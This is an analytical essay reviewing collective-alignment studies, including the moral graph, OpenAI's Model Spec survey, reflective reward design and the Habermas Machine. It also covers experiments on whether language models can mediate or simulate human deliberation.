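Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that searching for broad agreement rewards vague statements. For example, one principle in the public constitution was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". They tried a different method with a grant from Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024.

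The study's 500 participants were representative of the US in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave and do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

The language model GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what a chatbot should consider when it replies. If someone answered with a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the person had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers as a *values card*, which the participant could edit. A card might tell the chatbot to help the girl find more experienced people in her life, or to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing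 any other agenda. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

Participants next judged which of two values was wiser. The researchers called a new value wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the old one. That could happen because the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one, or because it balanced the old one against something else. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

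PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, determined the winning values. It gives a win over a highly ranked value more weight than a win over a low-ranked one. Suppose value Y beats three values that beat nothing, and value Z beats only Y. Counting wins would put Y ahead, three to one. PageRank, with its usual settings, puts Z first because Z receives most of Y's score.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that this brings out the views of people with relevant experience. They found 60 interviews in which the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value these women gave most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. This is weak evidence because it concerns one value on one question, and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%).

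Participants in this project had to explain themselves, and the stories gave them a reason to revise a value. But the researchers designed each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and presented no argument against it. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A further study could test this by showing other participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both stories, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than participants' considered judgement.

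Of the participants, 89% felt well represented and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The method also scored higher on survey questions about legitimacy than two Polis exercises that the researchers ran for comparison. These answers show that people liked the process, but a participant could feel well represented by a card that a chatbot helped her write without ever having heard an objection to it.

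The median participant took 15 minutes. If that was also the mean, the 500 participants spent about 125 hours in total, or more than an hour for each value in the graph.

Developers could train a model on the graph by finding the top-ranked value for a situation, then having raters or a language model score possible replies by how well they follow that value. Nobody had done this when the paper appeared, though the team said it was fine-tuning a model on a larger graph. The experiment therefore shows that people can produce such a graph, but not how a model trained on one would behave.

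### Rankings for OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal reply. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good reply. They did not discuss the prompts with one another or rank the replies a second time.

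A language model then ranked the same replies by following the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' preferences, because developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model could therefore have agreed with participants because of that training rather than because of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

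OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

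The public's answers changed a document, but OpenAI did not report how those changes affected a trained model. It also acknowledged that participants had judged each reply in isolation, so they could rank replies to a request for erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent. Its list of improvements includes "more time for deliberation".

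OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies of about the same size. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

### Reflection before a preference is recorded

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that prompts each person to reflect and then makes a reward model for that person alone. They tested it on 30 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Of these, 21 watched clips of a simulated farm on which four agents each own an orchard, and judged whether one of the agents behaved respectfully. The other nine judged crashes from the Moral Machine. On the farm, the system worked as follows:

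1. It showed a few clips that differed widely from one another. The participant said whether the agent was respectful in each, and why.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested others, such as whether the agent took its neighbours' apples. The participant said which of them mattered.
3. Participants who now saw the question differently could judge the first clips again.
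4. The system looked for the clip it was least sure how to label and asked about that one too.
5. A language model read the whole conversation and predicted the participant's verdicts on new clips.

In step 4, the system measured its own uncertainty as

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where the two probabilities are those the language model gives to each label. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, and probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. The participant's time therefore goes to the cases from which the system can learn most.

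After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 new cases, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the predictions. In the farm cases, the system was right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. These figures are adjusted because one label was much more common than the other. In the crash cases, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 53%, but this result comes from only nine people and was on the border of statistical significance.

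For the crashes, however, a simpler method worked better. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels, without explanations, predicted 79% of the others. Participants took about 14 seconds per label, or seven minutes for 30, while the dialogue took more than 18 minutes. On the farm, where a verdict could depend on a whole sequence of moves, the same kind of network predicted only 59%.

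The result suggests that a developer who wants to predict choices between familiar kinds of option may get more from seven minutes of labelling than from 18 minutes of conversation. But the network may also have benefited from reflection, because participants gave the plain labels it learned from after they had finished the dialogue. The dialogue system ran on GPT-3.5, which current models far outperform, and a newer model might learn more from the same conversation.

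The dialogue took 16 minutes to collect judgements with explanations on four clips, or 18 minutes on six crashes. Each judgement took three to four minutes, at least 13 times as long as a plain label.

Only eight of the 30 participants chose to go back in step 3, seven of them in the farm study. In interviews, though, several said their idea of respect had changed, sometimes because of a feature the language model had suggested. Whoever designs the suggestions therefore has some of the influence that an assembly's organisers have when they choose its witnesses.

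| Project | Participants | Reasons they saw | Discussion | Chance to answer again | Model trained on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Other people's statements, without a required reason | None | No | One language model, for research |
| Moral graph | 500 US adults | A story in favour of each change of value | With a chatbot | They could edit their values card | None when the paper appeared |
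| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Only their own | None | No | None reported |
| Reflective dialogue | 30 people at one university | Features that a language model suggested | With a chatbot | Yes, and 8 of 30 used it | A reward model for each person |

None of the four projects had participants exchange reasons with one another. Participants in the company-backed deliberative polls did discuss the questions, but no company committed to following their conclusions.

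### Repeats, abstentions and written reasons

Developers can learn something about how settled a judgement is without a long conversation. The quickest method is to ask some questions twice. If a rater answers 30 questions at 15 seconds each, repeating three of them adds 45 seconds. Developers could use these repeats, one of the tests for non-attitudes, to identify which questions need a briefing or a discussion, though a rater may give the same answer twice without having thought it through.

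An option to abstain takes even less effort to add, but it helps only if the rule for combining votes makes use of it. Polis lets people pass, but the consensus score counts a pass as a disagreement. If 80% of each group agree with a statement and the other 20% pass, it scores 0.64, the same as if the 20% had voted against it. Yet a briefing might win over most of the people who passed, whereas those who voted against the statement have already made up their minds. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people passed on, but they published the votes so that others can.

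Written reasons take longer than rankings, but they are most useful when someone has to turn choices into rules. Suppose most raters prefer a reply that declines to write a joke about a politician. They may think that chatbots should stay out of politics, or they may have found the joke in the other reply cruel. Only the first reason supports a ban on political humour, but the rankings would be identical. OpenAI's researchers could use participants' explanations to tell such cases apart. However, someone who writes a reason alone has not had to defend it against objections.

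### The moral choices behind the vote

All these methods seem to spare developers from having to choose a moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that this only moves the moral choices somewhere else. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to elicit and measure them, and which rule combines them. (They are following an earlier critique from 2020 by a different Baum, Seth Baum.)

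Collective Constitutional AI involved all three kinds of choice. The researchers left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, although it may still affect them. They removed statements asking the AI to report illegal activity because the model could not do so. Their scoring rule could also change which statement won. Suppose the larger of two groups makes up 65% of participants. Statement P has the support of 90% of that group and 50% of the smaller one, while statement Q has the support of 74% of both. P leads the overall vote by 76% to 74%, but Q has the higher consensus score, by 0.55 to 0.45. Choosing between overall support and agreement across groups is itself a moral judgement, and the researchers cannot derive it from the votes.

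Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish between combining people's views and weighing the considerations in a single case. In their example, an automated moderator must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. The public might vote for both a principle that protects children and one that preserves historical evidence, but those votes don't settle which should prevail here. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and acknowledged that resolving them needs much more human input. The moral graph handles them better because people can vote that, in a particular context, a value that balances two others is wiser than either.

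In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback. A supporter of this view can accept that every rule for combining votes involves a moral choice, but point out that developers make such a choice anyway. A company that trains one reward model on the clicks of many raters has adopted a rule, often without examining it, and can at least use social choice theory to find out what that rule favours.

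This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that developers should stop consulting the public, but it doesn't support a company's claim that its model simply reflects what people want.

Organisers of a deliberation must also choose a briefing, witnesses and moderators, and the effects of these choices are harder to check than those of a voting rule. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, so a critic can apply a different rule to the same votes and see which principles would no longer be selected, but testing a different briefing would require new participants. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining the public's will with expert knowledge, which raises a similar question about who chooses the experts.

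### Comparing models trained before and after deliberation

The most direct test of whether deliberation matters for AI would be to train one model on people's moral judgements from before a discussion and another on the same people's judgements from after it. Researchers would keep everything else the same, as Huang and colleagues did with their two constitutions, and compare the models on new cases. They would also train two models on the first and second answers of a control group that did not deliberate, to measure how much the models differ when people change their answers without deliberating.

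The Waterloo experiment included a comparison that resembles part of this test. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that the weaker of the two reward models used only what participants had said before the reflection stage, while the stronger used the whole conversation. On the crashes, the weaker model predicted 53% of participants' later labels and the stronger predicted 65%, so on average they must have disagreed in at least 12% of cases.

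That difference need not mean that anyone changed their mind. According to the 2024 account, the stronger model also had explanations of extra examples, so it may simply have had more information about views that had stayed the same. (The 2025 paper instead describes the weaker model as having examples chosen in the same way but no reflective dialogue.) The test also favoured the stronger model because participants gave all their labels after reflecting. Wherever reflection had changed a view, the earlier explanations supported the wrong answer. A fairer comparison would also have collected labels before the dialogue.

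The formula for tuning a model suggests that a full test would be most likely to find an effect where support for an option is close to 50%. Suppose deliberation raises support from 45% to 55%. With the weak penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), a model that starts with no preference would go from choosing the option 12% of the time to 88%. If support rose from 70% to 80% instead, the model would choose the option almost every time both before and after deliberation.

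A constitution has a similar threshold. If support for a statement rose from 84% to 86% in both Polis groups, its score would rise from 0.71 to 0.74, enough to include it in the public constitution. The effect on the model might still be small, because the statement would be one of 95 ideas.

If researchers ran the test on questions with large majorities, the two models could therefore behave alike even if many participants had changed their minds. Researchers would learn more from questions on which people are almost evenly divided, but individual answers to those questions also tend to be the least stable, so the control group is essential.

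## Whether language models can mediate or simulate deliberation

Running that test on many questions would take thousands of hours of people's time. Language models could save some of it in two ways. A model can mediate, for example by drafting a statement that the members of a group then criticise and vote on, and people still give the verdicts. Models can also simulate a deliberation by playing the participants, in which case no person considers the question.

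### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024, and members of the team discuss it further in an essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* About 5,700 people in the UK took part in the research, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*. In groups of up to five, they considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

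1. Each participant writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts, which the participants then rank themselves.
5. Participants criticise the winning statement. The system uses their criticisms to draft and select revised statements, and participants rank those too.
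6. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, picks the draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tariq discuss whether heavy drinkers should get lower priority for a donated kidney. One draft favours lower priority, another favours equal priority, and the third says that priority should depend on how much each patient would benefit. The reward model predicts these rankings:

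- Rosa: lower priority, benefit, equal priority.
- Sam: equal priority, benefit, lower priority.
- Tariq: benefit, equal priority, lower priority.

The statement about benefit beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the system selects it. If the reward model had ranked Tariq's first two choices in the wrong order, the statement about equal priority would have won. According to the essay, such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words.

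Participants preferred the machine's statements to human-written ones 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a score gap of only 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Participants found the machine's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but no better or worse at including the minority's. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. However, the mediators were people playing the role, so an experienced professional might do better.

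Groups were less divided after the process. The researchers repeated the study with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, and on some topics opinions in different groups moved in the same direction. Participants never talked to one another directly, so a dominant speaker cannot explain these shifts. A statement written to win approval might still sway people by its wording, but the researchers found no relationship between bias in the statements and how opinions changed. Participants also said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

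The first round of statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. The statements written after the criticisms gave minority views more than their proportional weight. This may be reasonable, since people whose views are missing from a draft have the most to criticise. But it means a developer cannot tell from the final statement how many people held each view.

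### What approval of a statement shows

Flechtner objects that high rankings do not show that participants reasoned their way to common ground, since the model may just have found wording that everyone could accept. He suggests measuring the Deliberative Reason Index before and after deliberation to see whether people's reasons and preferences have become more consistent with each other.

In the example, Rosa and Sam could both accept the statement about benefit and still disagree about drinkers, because the statement does not settle who should get the kidney if a drinker and a non-drinker would benefit equally. A model trained on the statement would learn nothing about the question the group set out to answer.

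This problem could get worse in larger groups. The essay acknowledges that seeking approval from many people might produce bland statements. It proposes dividing 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables, finding a common statement at each table, and then merging the statements in two more rounds. Participants could check the statements at every level, but each merger might remove more of the disagreement.

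The Habermas Machine also leaves out much of what a deliberative poll provides. Its designers chose not to address the quality of information, so participants received no balanced briefing. They saw other people's reasons only through the group statement. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, but accepts that its method does little to build trust or empathy between participants.

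A software moderator that lets people talk to one another avoids some of these problems. The essay cites a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions run by the Stanford platform's automated moderator as highly as those with human moderators. These ratings measure how satisfied participants were and not whether they changed their opinions.

### Simulated participants who read a briefing

Simulation would save far more time, but only if models change their answers as people do. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using data from America in One Room, the deliberative poll in Dallas. They gave a language model 13 characteristics of each of the 526 participants, such as age, party, income and state. The model answered the poll's questions as that person, first without the briefing and then with it.

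The table shows the average change on five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters "don't know enough". Answers ran from 0 to 10, and a positive change means more hostility.

| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

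GPT-5.1's answers moved in the wrong direction, and three other models' answers moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far. The last three models in the table were each run on only 100 simulated people. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where its answers moved the wrong way on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about the opposing party. Wali and Tayyab think the models were reproducing stereotypes of partisans instead of responding to the briefing, but note that behaviour alone cannot show what happens inside a model.

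In another test, the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the fall among real people after a weekend. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. But the result also suggests that adding almost any text before a question can change a model's answers. If we treat the 0.75-point fall as a control group's change, the political briefing itself changed hostility by −0.61 points for Gemini and +1.25 points for GPT-5.1.

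Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the comparison with people is also uneven, because the models received only the briefing while the real participants also had discussions and access to experts. People who only read a briefing usually change their opinions little, so DeepSeek V3's tiny shift may be closer to how such readers would respond than it appears from the table. Letting the simulated people see one another's answers reduced GPT-5.1's reversals from four questions to one, but raised Gemini's shift from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift.

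### Simulated discussions

Flechtner had groups of five agents (separate instances of a language model) discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. He used versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi K2 Thinking. A third of the 1,980 runs had no discussion and served as a control. An automated measure of respect and justification scored the model discussions about as highly as human ones. But even when the instructions stated the norms of good deliberation, the Deliberative Reason Index rose by only about 0.03 relative to the control, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The largest gain was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on begging in Uppsala and health-care reform in Switzerland, which are more ethically contested.

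The agents also began with much less disagreement. The average distance between two agents' survey answers was 6.5, compared with 18.8 for two assembly members. This is unsurprising, since most groups consisted of one model with identical instructions. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot of 60 discussions in which each agent received values drawn from real members' answers. The distance rose to 27.7, above the human level, but the index still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the options, whereas assembly members came to agree more about both. The pilot covered only three topics and two models.

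Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent was given the starting answer of one real person. Among the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% reached full agreement in the original human discussions, compared with 85% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the participants in its chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

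When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", the agents agreed in 99% of the reasoning-mode groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Groups of agents using another model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did on the original puzzle.

Unlike the puzzle, a moral question has no answer key, and simulated discussions of it may err in a different way. In a small exploratory test, Shao replayed a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring. This time the agents stayed closer to their starting opinions than the 20 real participants had. A developer therefore can't correct simulated discussions by assuming they always overstate agreement.

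Keshmirian and colleagues had six models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ) rate sacrificial dilemmas alone and after discussions between two or three copies of the same model. All six became more utilitarian about causing direct, personal harm after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, if 40% of the solo ratings were above the midpoint, roughly 55% of the group ratings would be.

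This resembles the shift in the Munich groups but not the one in the Chinese adults, who became less willing to push the man off the footbridge. The models may also have shifted for different reasons than people did. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models became more impartial and others less bound by rules. Their results for individual models better support the claim about rules, since five of the six became more willing to accept harming someone as a means, while none showed a reliable increase in impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

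Whether a model revises its verdict in a debate can depend more on the model than on the arguments. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes that had divided users of a Reddit forum. Both models answered at the same time, and if they disagreed, each saw the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Across all 1,000 disputes, the share of verdicts a model revised ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.1 to 41.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

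These figures understate how often some models revised their judgements when they disagreed, because they include disputes on which the pair agreed from the start. The table divides each model's revisions by the number of disputes on which the pair initially disagreed.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Revisions per initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
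| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |

When GPT-4.1 answered before seeing the other model's view, the debate usually ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 had started with. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed strongly to verdicts it had already seen. Organisers could therefore change the outcome of a simulated debate just by changing the order of speakers.

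### Whether newer models would do better

Most of these models already have successors, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The direction of the errors is also hard to predict, because models from the same period erred in opposite directions. Flechtner cites a 2025 comparison in which 54 models scored 0.18 on average on the Deliberative Reason Index and 526 assembly participants scored 0.34. Newer, larger and reasoning models had no consistent advantage, so developers cannot assume that progress will fix the problem.

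Each new model therefore needs its own test. Wali and Tayyab recommend first holding a small deliberative poll on the subject and rejecting any model whose answers move in the wrong direction. The poll should be recent, because a newer model may have been trained on the published results from Dallas and could repeat them even if it can't predict how people would respond to another question. GPT-5.1's results on policy differed from its results on the opposing party, which suggests that a model that passes on one topic may fail on the next. Having to repeat human polls removes much of the expected saving.

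The Habermas Machine faces a milder version of this problem, since people can reject a bad draft. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, both of the machine's models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. A newer model might write better drafts but would not necessarily predict people's rankings better. In the original research, the Chinchilla reward model predicted them better than a larger, more advanced model that had not been trained on participants' preferences.

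### What each method could add to training data

A mediated discussion can supply real people's judgements. The most useful records are each participant's private verdict before and after the discussion, and the written opinions and criticisms. Developers could use the group statement as a candidate principle if each participant then voted on it separately and applied it to hard cases, such as a choice between two patients who would benefit equally. They should not count the reward model's predicted rankings as votes. Participants would also need a balanced briefing and time to think for their final verdicts to count as considered judgements.

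Simulated discussions should not supply verdicts. A model trained on them would learn what another model predicts people would say, including that model's stereotypes, and Wali and Tayyab warn that such data could make those stereotypes self-perpetuating. Simulations could help organisers prepare for a real discussion by helping them find unclear questions and objections missing from the briefing. For example, if the simulated participants keep asking whether the heavy drinker has stopped drinking, the organisers can add that detail before the real group meets.
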